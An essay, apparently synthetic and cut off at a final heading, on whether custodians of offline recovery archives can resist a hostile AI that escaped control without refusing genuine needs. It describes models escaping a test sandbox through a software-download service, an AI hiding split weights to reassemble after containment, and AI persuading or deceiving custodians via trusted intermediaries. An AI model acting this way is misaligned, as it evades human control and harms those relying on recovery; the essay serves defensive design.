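# The rigidity dilemma: unpersuadable archive custodians and timely, legitimate recovery

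## The archive, its custodians and the argument for a dilemma

A recovery archive is an offline store of known-good software, hardware or designs, from which people could rebuild trustworthy computing after an attacker has corrupted the machines in ordinary use. It might hold operating systems, compilers (programs that translate human-written code into machine instructions), firmware, spare processors, and the manuals needed to make more of them. Custodians are the people with the power to open the archive, alone or jointly. They look after the contents, check who is asking and why, and decide on release, which means handing over some or all of the archive, or a copy.

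The attacker in this case is a hostile AI, meaning an AI system outside human control that is still active and works against recovery. If it cannot break into the archive, it may try to talk a custodian into opening it. Custodians can protect themselves by following strict rules and ignoring every plea. The rigidity dilemma is that the same strictness may make them turn away a hospital or a government that really needs the contents, in a situation nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

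Parts of such an archive already exist. GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* describes a vault in a disused Arctic coal mine, where the code-hosting company has stored 188 reels of film. The film holds a snapshot of every active public code repository on its site as of 2 February 2020. The vault also holds a "Tech Tree", a mostly human-readable collection on how people make computers and software. GitHub built the vault to last a thousand years and decorated it so that distant descendants would notice it, whereas an archive that has to survive a living enemy would have reason to be inconspicuous.

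Government planning for cyberattacks is closer in purpose. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* summarises October 2025 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The agency asks operators of critical infrastructure to prepare to run vital systems cut off from other networks for three months, to keep known-good backups of firmware and configuration offline, and to be able to rebuild those systems completely. Similar American guidance, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, is based on a worst case in which operators can trust neither the internet nor their suppliers and attackers already have a foothold in the control network. Custodians would work in roughly these conditions, with an AI in place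 of the human attackers.

### Why the archive stays offline

The shipping company Maersk learned the value of a disconnected copy by accident. Its roughly 150 domain controllers, the servers that decide which users may enter which systems, copied their data to one another so that any of them could stand in for the rest. Bekker (2018) recounts that nobody had planned for malware that would wipe them all at once. In 2017, NotPetya wiped every controller except one in Ghana, which survived because a power cut had taken it off the network before the attack.

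Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, deliberately tested the same point. They assumed that an attacker had already taken over an AI agent running on a user's machine, for instance through instructions hidden in a web page, and that the agent then corrupted its own memory and settings. They compared backups that the agent's user account could reach with backups it could not. Both kinds repaired ordinary corruption. When the attack also targeted the backups, only the unreachable kind survived. In a further check, the unreachable backups restored the files byte for byte after all eight attacks the team tried.

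The barrier in that experiment was only a difference in permissions on one machine, and the researchers assumed the operating system was trustworthy. An AI that could subvert the operating system would remove the barrier, so an archive meant to survive such an AI needs a physical gap. Even with that gap, someone still has to pick a backup that predates the corruption, a problem the experiment also left unsolved. An older archive is more likely to be clean but less likely to run on current hardware.

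A small opening can be enough to defeat isolation. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had escaped a closed environment through an internal service for downloading approved software, and had then broken into another company. An archive with a standing connection for distributing software would have much the same weakness. Without that connection, the contents can leave only through a custodian.

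### Recovering while the AI is still active

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, gives the fullest account of why people might start rebuilding before defeating the AI. He defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Response plans can help only where regaining control is still possible, and he sets out a sequence of steps for those cases.

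Responders first try to contain the AI by targeting what it needs to operate at scale, which he lists as data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power. The measures range from isolating a system within a single facility to shutting down power and production across whole regions. He thinks the loss of food, water and medical supplies from such regional shutdowns could affect billions of people. Containment limits the damage, but the AI may survive it.

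The next step is threat neutralization, the removal of the AI itself, and responders should lift the containment measures only after that. Lifting them earlier, Gruetzemacher warns, "essentially resets the clock to the pre-containment conditions". In his example, an AI splits its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) before containment and hides the pieces on many consumer devices. A small program there follows the news and reassembles the model when reports suggest that the emergency is easing. An AI still running in a confined state might also keep using deception and persuasion against the people trying to remove it.

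Recovery, the restoring of ordinary life, is nominally the last step. But Gruetzemacher concedes that it can begin after containment alone, although neutralization makes it easier and less painful. The pressure to begin early would be great, since the harm from a shutdown grows every day. He also expects a surviving AI to keep quiet, which would make switching things back on very tempting. So custodians could well receive their first requests while the AI still exists, and they could learn little from its silence about whether it was gone.

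The surest remedies he describes are to leave some containment measures in place indefinitely or to replace the network and computing infrastructure. He doubts that anyone would choose either unless the damage were near-existential. A recovery archive would make replacement more practical by supplying clean parts to start from, but it would also give a surviving AI a strong reason to take an interest in it.

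Gruetzemacher leaves two steps out of his framework, detection (noticing that an incident is under way) and verification (confirming what is happening). He argues that response should work even where both work badly. That is plausible for cutting off a data centre, which stops the machines inside whether or not anyone has understood the incident correctly. It does not carry over to custodians, because release helps only if they are right about who is asking and what the AI can still do, and they need some way to find out both.

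Existing preparedness work gives custodians little guidance. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. They add that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone notices. A custodian might therefore wait for an official declaration when governments have not yet defined what would prompt one.

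*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, sorts loss-of-control incidents by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. "Deviation" covers minor, easily contained harm. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but people can still contain it, perhaps with great difficulty, and "strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. A recovery archive is useful mainly in the bounded case. The report also recommends emergency plans that are easy to enact. This is sensible advice for shutting a system down, but it has a drawback for an archive, because a release procedure that is easy for honest people to start is also easy for an impostor.

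### What each mistake would cost

A wrongful release is one that serves the hostile AI. The most direct result is the loss of the last clean copy. Undetected changes to the archive could be worse than its destruction, because people would still trust it and would copy the AI's changes into every machine they restored from it.

The AI might also search a copy of the archive for flaws and have attacks ready before the rebuilt systems are switched on. Known-good software is free of tampering, but it still has flaws, and the models in the OpenAI incident got out through one that nobody had known about. The danger depends on what the archive holds. The code in GitHub's vault was already public, so an intruder would mainly learn which versions the rebuilders planned to use. Private chip designs would reveal far more. Finally, even if the AI gets nothing else from a release, it can learn where the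 archive is, which could lead to a physical attack or pressure on the people nearby.

A refusal is wrongful when the requester is legitimate and the need is genuine. A requester is legitimate if the archive's rules entitle that person or body to ask, and a need is genuine if release would serve the recovery the archive was built for. Answering too late counts as refusal. A wrongful refusal means that hospitals, power and communications come back later than they could have, and people are harmed in the meantime.

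Some of those turned away will rebuild from whatever equipment they have rather than wait. Experience with ransomware (malware that locks up data for payment) suggests how that can go wrong. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (Chiu, 2026) reviewed research and incident reports on attacks against manufacturers. Responders often cannot tell when the intruder first got in or whether the intruder reached the backups, and a machine they restore may reinfect clean ones. Custodians therefore cannot assume that refusing is always safe. If the intruder is an AI hiding in the old equipment, a refusal can help it almost as much as a release would.

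### The argument in four premises

The dilemma can be put as an argument.

1. A capable AI can argue a custodian who weighs arguments into a wrongful release.
2. Only a custodian whose conduct no argument can change is safe from this.
3. Some genuine needs will not fit rules written in advance.
4. An AI can imitate whatever would trigger an exception for such needs.

Therefore every procedure either admits the AI or refuses some genuine needs.

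If custodians weigh arguments, the AI can persuade them to make a wrongful release (first premise). The only alternative is custodians whom no argument can move, and they must act on a release rule, a set of conditions fixed in advance (second premise). Some genuine needs fall outside that rule (third premise). Custodians will refuse those needs unless the rule has an exception, a provision for release outside its ordinary terms, usually in an emergency. If it does, the AI can trigger that exception (fourth premise).

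Security engineering gives the first premise some support. Gruetzemacher, drawing on work at RAND, wants defences that block an AI's reliable lines of attack and leave it only uncertain ones, such as persuading people. An offline archive does this, so the better its physical protection, the more effort we should expect an AI to put into persuading its custodians. Stix and colleagues likewise warn that future systems may manipulate poorly informed people into granting them more access. The premise also needs experimental evidence of how well AI systems persuade people.

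The second premise can be questioned because it assumes that a custodian is either open to argument or closed to everything. Some people might change course after seeing physical evidence but not after hearing an argument. The premise is also narrower than it may seem, since being unpersuadable protects custodians only against argument. If the AI can forge the ordinary conditions for release, even the most rigid custodian will approve the release.

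Premise three seems the hardest to deny. Nobody has lived through the event that the rules would have to anticipate, and the people who study it do not agree on how to define it. But the premise does not establish how many genuine needs would fall outside a well-written rule. If there are very few, a rigid archive might still be worth having.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, because it makes a claim about every possible trigger. A single trigger would defeat the argument if people in genuine need could produce it, the AI could not, and custodians could tell the difference without judging anyone's reasoning.

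Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is only about what can happen, not how often. A procedure that lets the AI in once in ten thousand attempts counts as "admitting" it, just as one that lets it in half the time does. The difference would matter a great deal to an archive's designers. Even if the dilemma is sound, good design could still make admission much rarer.

There appear to be no direct studies of custodians facing a hostile AI. The evidence therefore comes from related subjects, including AI persuasion experiments, fraud, nuclear command and the economics of rules and exceptions, and most of it applies to archives only by analogy. The following sections test the premises in turn, starting with how far an AI could persuade a custodian.

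## How far an AI can persuade a custodian

The best evidence on the first premise, that an AI can argue a custodian into a wrongful release, comes from experiments on ordinary people. These experiments measure how well current AI systems change participants' minds, and recent ones compare the systems with very skilled human persuaders.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments (with hypotheses and methods fixed in advance) covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 paid survey participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured persuasion in points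 on the 0-to-100 scale, relative to people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The AI persuaders were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders included random crowd workers, laypeople who had come through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations, and competitive debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

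| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI was more persuasive than every group, and no individual layperson or debater had an estimated effect above the AI's average. Forty-three debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They then made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about a point, which could be due to chance.

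Most of the AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write and how fast. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half over each, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it only tied with the coached debaters. An archive could copy that restriction, for instance by accepting requests only on a short form, but its custodians would still face an AI as persuasive as the best-prepared elite debaters in the study.

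The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. These are correlations between 13 group averages, so they do not prove that the claims caused the persuasion, but they fit the result of the slowed-down test.

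Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. A custodian who has time to check claims is better placed than someone in a 14-minute chat, but one who doesn't check them should put little trust in the feeling that a detailed request is honest.

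The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. AI persuasion can therefore change what people do, at least when it costs them no more than £1.

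The effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

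This fading is less reassuring for an archive than for an election. An AI has to persuade a custodian only once, and a custodian who regrets the decision a month later cannot take back the copy. The follow-up also came too late to show how much of the effect would fade within a day or a week, which the designer of a cooling-off period would want to know.

### From a changed opinion to an opened archive

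A 13-point shift in average opinion is far from a decision to open an archive. A custodian whose support for release rises from 5 to 18 out of 100 will still refuse. But some participants changed their views by more than the average. Among those who began by opposing the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the human groups. Those reversals are closer to what an AI would need from a custodian.

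Even so, the participants had little reason to resist persuasion, since they were discussing policies on which reasonable people disagree and lost nothing by changing their minds. Custodians would have training, a rule to follow, and some idea of the harm a mistake could do. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who would not volunteer for such conversations may respond differently, and that a £1 donation is a low-stakes choice.

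Other work suggests that people's actions can differ from their opinions. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The AI argued for one side of a choice about public policy, investments or health supplements, while a comparison group read cards slanted toward the same side.

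On investments, the AI changed more minds than the cards did and got more people to stake bonus money on their choice. On policy, it got more people to agree to sign a petition but did not clearly increase donations. On health, it changed some opinions without clearly affecting what people were willing to do. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in almost every comparison. It would be unwise to apply a success rate from any of these settings to custodians.

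The same experiments suggest that teaching custodians to recognise manipulation may not be enough. Akbulut and colleagues gave two versions of the AI the same hidden goal, but explicitly told one to manipulate and the other not to deceive. In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the first version's replies contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8 per cent of the second's. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded people. A custodian who looked only for emotional pressure might miss a calm case built on selected facts.

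A hostile AI might well be more persuasive than the models in these studies, since it would have been capable enough to escape human control, but how much more persuasive is hard to guess. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the amount of factual detail in an AI's replies affected persuasion more than the size of the model did. Greater general capability may therefore make an AI only modestly more persuasive, although the researchers could not test an AI far more capable than today's.

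An AI's chance of persuading a custodian also depends on how many times it can try. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a success rate of 1 per cent, a hundred attempts would give the AI a 63 per cent chance. Real attempts would not be independent, because custodians would grow suspicious and warn one another, but an AI that can keep trying under new identities does not need to be very persuasive in any one attempt.

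### The AI-box experiment

None of the participants in those studies had resolved beforehand to refuse, but an older game tested people who had. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that sealing an AI much smarter than humans in a computer and speaking to it only by text would not make it harmless, because he thought it would talk someone into letting it out. He offered a test to people who said that nothing could persuade them, in which he would play the AI and they would play the "gatekeeper".

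The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours but could resist in any way, even by being illogical or just saying no. A gatekeeper who held out would win $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. The AI player could not offer real bribes or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release phrase did not count. Neither player could ever reveal what they had said. Before the first two games, the players had agreed only on the secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote the fuller rules afterwards, though he says he had kept to the AI player's side of them.

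He won both games. He later played three more for larger stakes, winning the first and losing the other two. The gatekeeper who gave in during the first of these has since explained that he had meant to be indifferent to the money because he was curious about the methods.

In replays by others, each side has won some games. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper, and by the end of 2013 counted three wins and three losses. Tuxedage still thinks that gatekeepers should win by default and that their defeats are anomalies. The gatekeeper who lost to Tuxedage later wrote that, after a fair bit of thought, they no longer stood by their decision to let the AI out. If that is typical, some of the AI players' wins depended on getting an answer before the gatekeeper had time to reflect.

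In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a later player, Datawitch, describes giving in after about four hours, with no money at stake, despite having thought it impossible to lose. The opponent was a housemate who knew Datawitch well. In the comments, other players mention winning easily as gatekeeper, and one of them wonders whether such wins usually go unreported. If they do, the published record makes gatekeepers look weaker than they are.

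These games are weak evidence for other reasons too. Because the conversations are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a gatekeeper was persuaded or had another motive, such as wanting people to take the danger of AI seriously. Everyone also knew that no actual AI would escape. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

The rules also remove most of the safeguards an archive would have. There is only one gatekeeper, who may not consult a committee or ask friends. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the game skips ahead a week. If the gatekeeper runs a test on the AI, the AI player decides the result. The AI also lacks some of its likely advantages, because the rules forbid tactics such as bribery, threats and outright trickery, and the player is only human. The games give some reason to doubt people who say they could never be persuaded, but they can't be used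 to estimate how often an AI would persuade a custodian working under an archive's procedures.

### Whether people can learn to resist

Warnings help people resist persuasion by an AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before a political conversation, some participants were told that AI systems can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in people's views by about 48 per cent. Also telling them which way the AI would argue made no detectable difference. Orchinik and Rand note that warnings may work differently when the AI is trying to change a factual belief, and a custodian's decision would depend largely on facts, such as whether the requester is who they claim to be.

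A longer lesson had a similar aim. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had participants play the part of a language model being trained, with examples of how such models come to persuade. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. Both groups then interacted with an AI that asked for a charitable donation, asked for money without any good cause, or recommended a hotel. Those who took the lesson had 42 per cent lower odds of being persuaded than the comparison group. The study had only 274 participants, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 65 per cent.

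For custodians, it matters whether such training makes people more discerning or just harder to persuade. If it only makes them stubborn, it reduces wrongful releases but adds wrongful refusals. Fan and colleagues found weak evidence of discernment. Among participants who gave money, those who had taken the lesson gave more to the charity and less to the AI with no good cause than the comparison group did, but this leaves out everyone who refused. Orchinik and Rand found that their warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally, but they leave open how to protect people from manipulative AI without losing the benefit of accurate AI.

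The evidence is clearer that people can learn to tell good advice from bad when they find out whether the advice was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants difficult questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with an AI. Some AIs always argued for the right answer and others always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the always-right AI 67 per cent of the time and the always-wrong one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the always-wrong AI persuaded participants 48 per cent of the time, and the always-right one did no better.

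People often got these questions wrong unaided, so the participants had less knowledge to rely on than a custodian who knows the archive well. Jones and colleagues found that true arguments had an advantage over false ones when people were already confident of their answer. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems were also better at resisting persuasion. Both findings suggest that it is worth choosing custodians carefully and making sure they know their subject.

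Custodians are harder to give feedback to. A custodian may never face a real request before the one that matters, may find out about a wrongful release only when the damage appears, and may never find out that a refusal was wrongful. Rehearsals with genuine and forged requests could provide feedback if someone told the custodians afterwards which were which. The experiment is less reassuring about an AI that keeps changing identity, because the participants had learned to distrust one particular adviser. Even then, they followed the always-wrong AI about a fifth of the time.

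Another approach is to let people practise on weakened versions of the arguments they will meet, which psychologists call inoculation. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes using it to prepare people to deal with AI, and cites a 2010 meta-analysis in which the resistance carried over to arguments the training had not covered. That would help custodians, who cannot know in advance which arguments an AI will use. But the meta-analysis predates conversational AI, and inoculation has yet to be shown to work against an AI that can change its approach with each reply.

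It is mostly unknown whether people resist persuasion better when they have something to lose. The prizes in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues went to the persuaders, and neither the warning experiment nor the lesson experiment tested this. Two gatekeepers won when the stakes rose in the AI-box experiments, which suggests that stakes may help, but two cases are far too few to rely on.

### Working through the people around a custodian

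An AI may be able to persuade a custodian without speaking to them. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay on an online forum, describes a hypothetical AI that wants a politician to stop trusting a loyal adviser. Over a month, remarks from the chief of staff, a think-tank report and letters from constituents all give the politician reasons to doubt the adviser. The AI has written or influenced all of them, but to the politician they look like independent sources that agree.

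Custodians could be misled in the same way. They would depend on engineers to tell them whether the AI was still running, on officials to tell them which authority was in charge, and on news reports for the state of the hospitals. If the AI had deceived those people, they would give custodians false information in good faith. Training custodians to resist a persuasive stranger would not help much, because the request might come from someone they had known for years.

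The essay argues that people would believe such an AI largely because its earlier advice had been useful. Jones and colleagues offer some support for this. In their last experiment, people followed AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent, and a record of being right increased trust in the AIs more than in the humans. The essay predicts that an AI would succeed with claims somewhat outside what people would normally accept and fail with plain absurdities. This is a problem for custodians, because the claim that the time has come to open the archive is not absurd and should at some point be true.

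The scenario also assumes that officials still rely on the AI every day. They would presumably stop after a recognised loss of control, and containment would cut many of the AI's channels. The risk is greater if nobody has noticed the incident, or if the AI had influenced appointments and procedures before anyone grew suspicious. Among other measures, the essay proposes using rival AI systems to expose each other's lies and limiting the memory that copies of an AI share, but its author doubts that any of them solves the problem. Custodians would at least need to know where each report came from, because six reports based on the same compromised source are no better evidence than one.

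Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even a persuasive AI has limited reach. Identity checks may keep it off the platforms where it would find its targets. People's limited attention and existing views have long made it difficult to change mass opinion lastingly. The long text conversations in which the AI did best are also hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. People might learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-written, but the researchers consider the evidence for this weak, because labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive.

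These limits protect a whole population better than they protect a few custodians. An AI trying to get an archive opened can concentrate on a handful of people and their advisers instead of changing mass opinion. Limited attention gives custodians little protection, because reading requests carefully is part of their job. Limited reach protects them more, since an archive can keep their names secret and restrict how anyone contacts them. But a hospital or government in genuine need must have some way to reach them, and the AI can try to use it too.

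## What it means to be unpersuadable

Warnings and lessons made people in those experiments harder to persuade, but did not make everyone immune. Under the second premise, a custodian is safe only if it is immune, meaning that no argument can change its conduct. Four quite different custodians could fit that description.

An isolated custodian never hears the argument for release. A steadfast custodian hears it and still thinks release would be wrong. A rule-bound custodian may come to think release would be right, but refuses anyway because the release rule forbids it. An unable custodian may want to help but cannot open the archive, perhaps because its lock will not open before a certain date.

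| Custodian | Protected against | Still exposed to | Cost when the need is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Arguments addressed to the custodian | False reports through whatever channel remains; force | Requesters cannot explain anything the rules did not foresee |
| Steadfast | Arguments, for as long as resolve lasts | Threats, bribes, exhaustion | A true explanation gets the same answer as a false one |
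| Rule-bound | Arguments that release would do good | Forged conditions; arguments that the rule should not apply here | Custodians turn away people they believe |
| Unable | Arguments, bribes and threats | Tampering with the lock; influence over whoever sets it | Nobody can help, even if everyone agrees |

Custodians can never be completely isolated, because people in genuine need must be able to reach them. If that channel carries only a code, the custodians must decide from the code alone. Steadfastness needs no equipment, but it is hard to test in advance. The gatekeepers in the AI-box experiment relied on little besides steadfastness, and several agreed to let the AI out.

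An AI with human accomplices has a reason to threaten steadfast and rule-bound custodians, because they can still open the archive. It has the same reason to threaten isolated custodians if the accomplices can find them. It would gain nothing by threatening unable custodians, because they cannot open the archive.

Only steadfastness requires a closed mind. Isolated and unable custodians can be as open to reason as anyone, because the protection they provide does not depend on what they think. The second premise is about conduct, so custodians who can learn could still satisfy it. It is less clear whether an archive that can respond to new facts could satisfy it too.

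### Ulysses and the Sirens

In the *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns Ulysses that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. On her advice, he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast so that he can hear the song and survive. If he begs them to untie him, they are to tie him tighter. The wax isolates the crew from the song, the ropes make Ulysses unable to act, and the order to tie him tighter gives the crew a rule to follow, so the plan doesn't depend on anyone being steadfast.

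The political theorist Jon Elster uses the episode to explain why people bind themselves. In *Ulysses Revisited*, the first chapter of his book *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he looks at cases where having fewer options is better than having more, contrary to the ordinary assumption. According to Verbeek (2007), the core of Elster's definition is that people bind themselves when they act now so that they lose at least one later option and gain none. The ropes meet this definition because they took away Ulysses' option of going to the Sirens, which a vow to ignore the song would have left open.

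Elster thinks a vow would not have stopped Ulysses from going to the Sirens. Verbeek explains that Elster takes people to prefer whatever they choose when they have the choice, so nobody can choose against their own preference. On this view, once the song had made Ulysses want the Sirens more than he wanted to get home, only a physical device could have kept him on course.

That argument depends largely on its definition, under which anyone who refuses a release must have preferred to refuse, so no custodian can be bound by a rule against their own preference. Yet plenty of people seem to keep rules that they would much rather break. Elster's doubt is still a sensible starting point for an archive that a single lapse could ruin. *Ulysses’ will* classes the use of outside constraints as self-control but not as willpower. If those constraints are strong enough, recruiters don't need to find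 custodians with exceptional willpower.

Ulysses had an easier task than a custodian would. His danger ended at a known place, so the crew could untie him once they had passed the island, without judging whether he had come to his senses. In the lecture *Ulysses Unbound*, which shares Elster's title, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In Homer's story, they should trust the Ulysses who gave the orders, because he knew everything that mattered before the song began.

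Now suppose that the ship is heading for rocks that only Ulysses can see. He shouts, but the crew can't hear him. When he struggles, they tighten the ropes, as he told them to, and the ship sinks because they all follow the plan.

Changing one part of the plan does not save the crew. If they take out the wax to hear Ulysses's warning, they also hear the song. If they untie him, they free a man who wants above all to reach the Sirens. An agreed hand signal for "rocks, turn left" would get past the wax, but Ulysses, under the spell, would use it to steer them to the island.

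A signal that only prompts a check could save Ulysses and his crew. Before they reach the island, Ulysses tells the crew that if he nods, they should drop a weighted line to measure the depth and turn out to sea if the water is getting shallow. Even if the song makes him nod, it cannot change the depth, so a false alarm only delays the crew a little. The wax and the ropes stay in place. The plan could still fail if a rock rose too steeply from deep water for the line to detect it, or if the crew measured too slowly.

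The crew with the sounding line meet the second premise's condition because no argument can change what they do, yet they can still respond to a danger they cannot see. The premise may therefore be true without making safe custodians useless to people in genuine need. But Ulysses had to anticipate rocks to tell the crew about the line, and measuring the depth would not have helped if the danger had been a fire below deck.

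### When it is rational to ignore an argument

Several philosophers have explained how it could be rational to refuse people whose argument one cannot answer, even though doing so feels unreasonable. Saul Kripke gave the most radical explanation in a 1972 talk that he published in 2011.

Suppose you know that a certain request is forged. Any evidence that it is genuine must then be misleading, and you can work this out before you see any. Accepting such evidence would mean losing a true belief. If that is what you most want to avoid, you should resolve now not to let any such evidence influence you. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) points out that Kripke was talking about a resolution made in advance, which is exactly what an archive would ask of its custodians. He found the conclusion paradoxical because rational people do not treat everything they know this way, but he later added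 that the dogmatic strategy is sometimes rational.

The usual reply, from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, is that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Once you have the evidence, you no longer know that it is misleading, so you are not entitled to dismiss it. Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, notes that this reply does not explain why you shouldn't take a pill beforehand that would stop you from ever changing your mind. For a custodian, a lock that cannot open would serve the same purpose as the pill.

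Simpson (2024), in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, rejects the earlier step that knowing something puts you in a position to know that all evidence against it is misleading. He describes a student, Elena, who knows from her teacher that there is an exam tomorrow. If a trustworthy friend told her that the exam was off, she would have no grounds for calling this misleading. A simpler problem for custodians is that their knowledge goes out of date. They may know on Monday that the AI is still running and be wrong by Friday.

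*Dogmatism and Dogmatism* makes the most practical objection, which is that people act on what they think they know and may be mistaken. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, accepts this but still defends a limited dogmatism. He argues that people can know an argument is misleading without finding its flaw, as with Zeno's argument that nothing moves. He thinks amateurs can sometimes resist such arguments better than experts, because they can tell themselves that a bad argument on a difficult subject would look good to them anyway.

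Fantl's principle is that you should disregard an argument if you know it is misleading, and he leaves it to others to explain how you can tell when you know. He compares it to the principle that a gun is safe to shoot if it is empty, which is true but can get someone killed if you wrongly think the gun is empty. A custodian who has found a forged signature may know enough to stop listening, but a bad feeling about the request is not enough.

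Scott Alexander defends ignoring arguments even when one doesn't know the right answer. In his Slate Star Codex essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in 2013, he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world and finding it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals just as obviously correct, and the rebuttals to those rebuttals too. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, whose theories were almost as convincing but contradicted one another. He decided that he could not judge arguments in this field and would go along with the professors.

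He reasons that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, you learn nothing about whether an argument is true from finding it convincing. We can express this as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the request is genuine divided by the probability of seeing it if the request is forged. Suppose a hospital and a hostile AI would each produce a convincing plea nine times out of ten. The ratio is then 1, and custodians should be as doubtful after the plea as they were before. If the hospital's exhausted staff would produce one only six times out of ten, the ratio falls to two-thirds, and a convincing plea becomes a mild reason for suspicion.

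Salow's work also supports this. His puzzle assumes that people will respond rationally to the evidence they get. He says that avoiding evidence need not be dogmatic when they won't, and allows that the same may be true when people expect to receive false evidence. A custodian facing a skilled and persuasive liar might have both problems.

Scott Alexander admits that although people who never learn to shut out arguments are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. For custodians, that could be a release rule that no longer makes sense. Alexander could also rely on professors, but after a loss of control, custodians might not know which experts the AI had already deceived.

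The ratio may not be exactly 1 either. Jones and colleagues found that true arguments had some advantage when people were already confident of their answer. Scott Alexander himself ignores only notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. Similarly, a custodian who understood processors could listen to an argument about which processors a hospital needed, but should ignore an eloquent argument that the AI was gone.

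The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of an exclusionary reason offers a way to accept an argument and still not act on it. Moore's critique of the idea, *Requiem for a Concept*, defines an exclusionary reason as a reason not to act for certain reasons. According to Heuer's *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (2023), Raz thinks that some obligations combine an ordinary reason for doing something with an exclusionary reason that protects it. A release rule could work this way if it gave custodians a reason to refuse and also barred them from acting on any plea that the case was special, however good the plea was. Custodians could then sincerely tell a requester that the argument may be right but that they are not allowed to act on it.

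The difficulty is deciding what to exclude. Heuer notes that obligations can give way, as when someone misses lunch with a friend because an elderly relative urgently needs help. If some urgent needs override a custodian's rule, the AI will claim to have such a need. If none do, custodians must refuse even in what they know is a real catastrophe, and it is hard to see how that could be rational. *Exclusionary Rules*, a 2018 book chapter, connects doubts about Raz's idea with a more general problem about rules.

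### The gap

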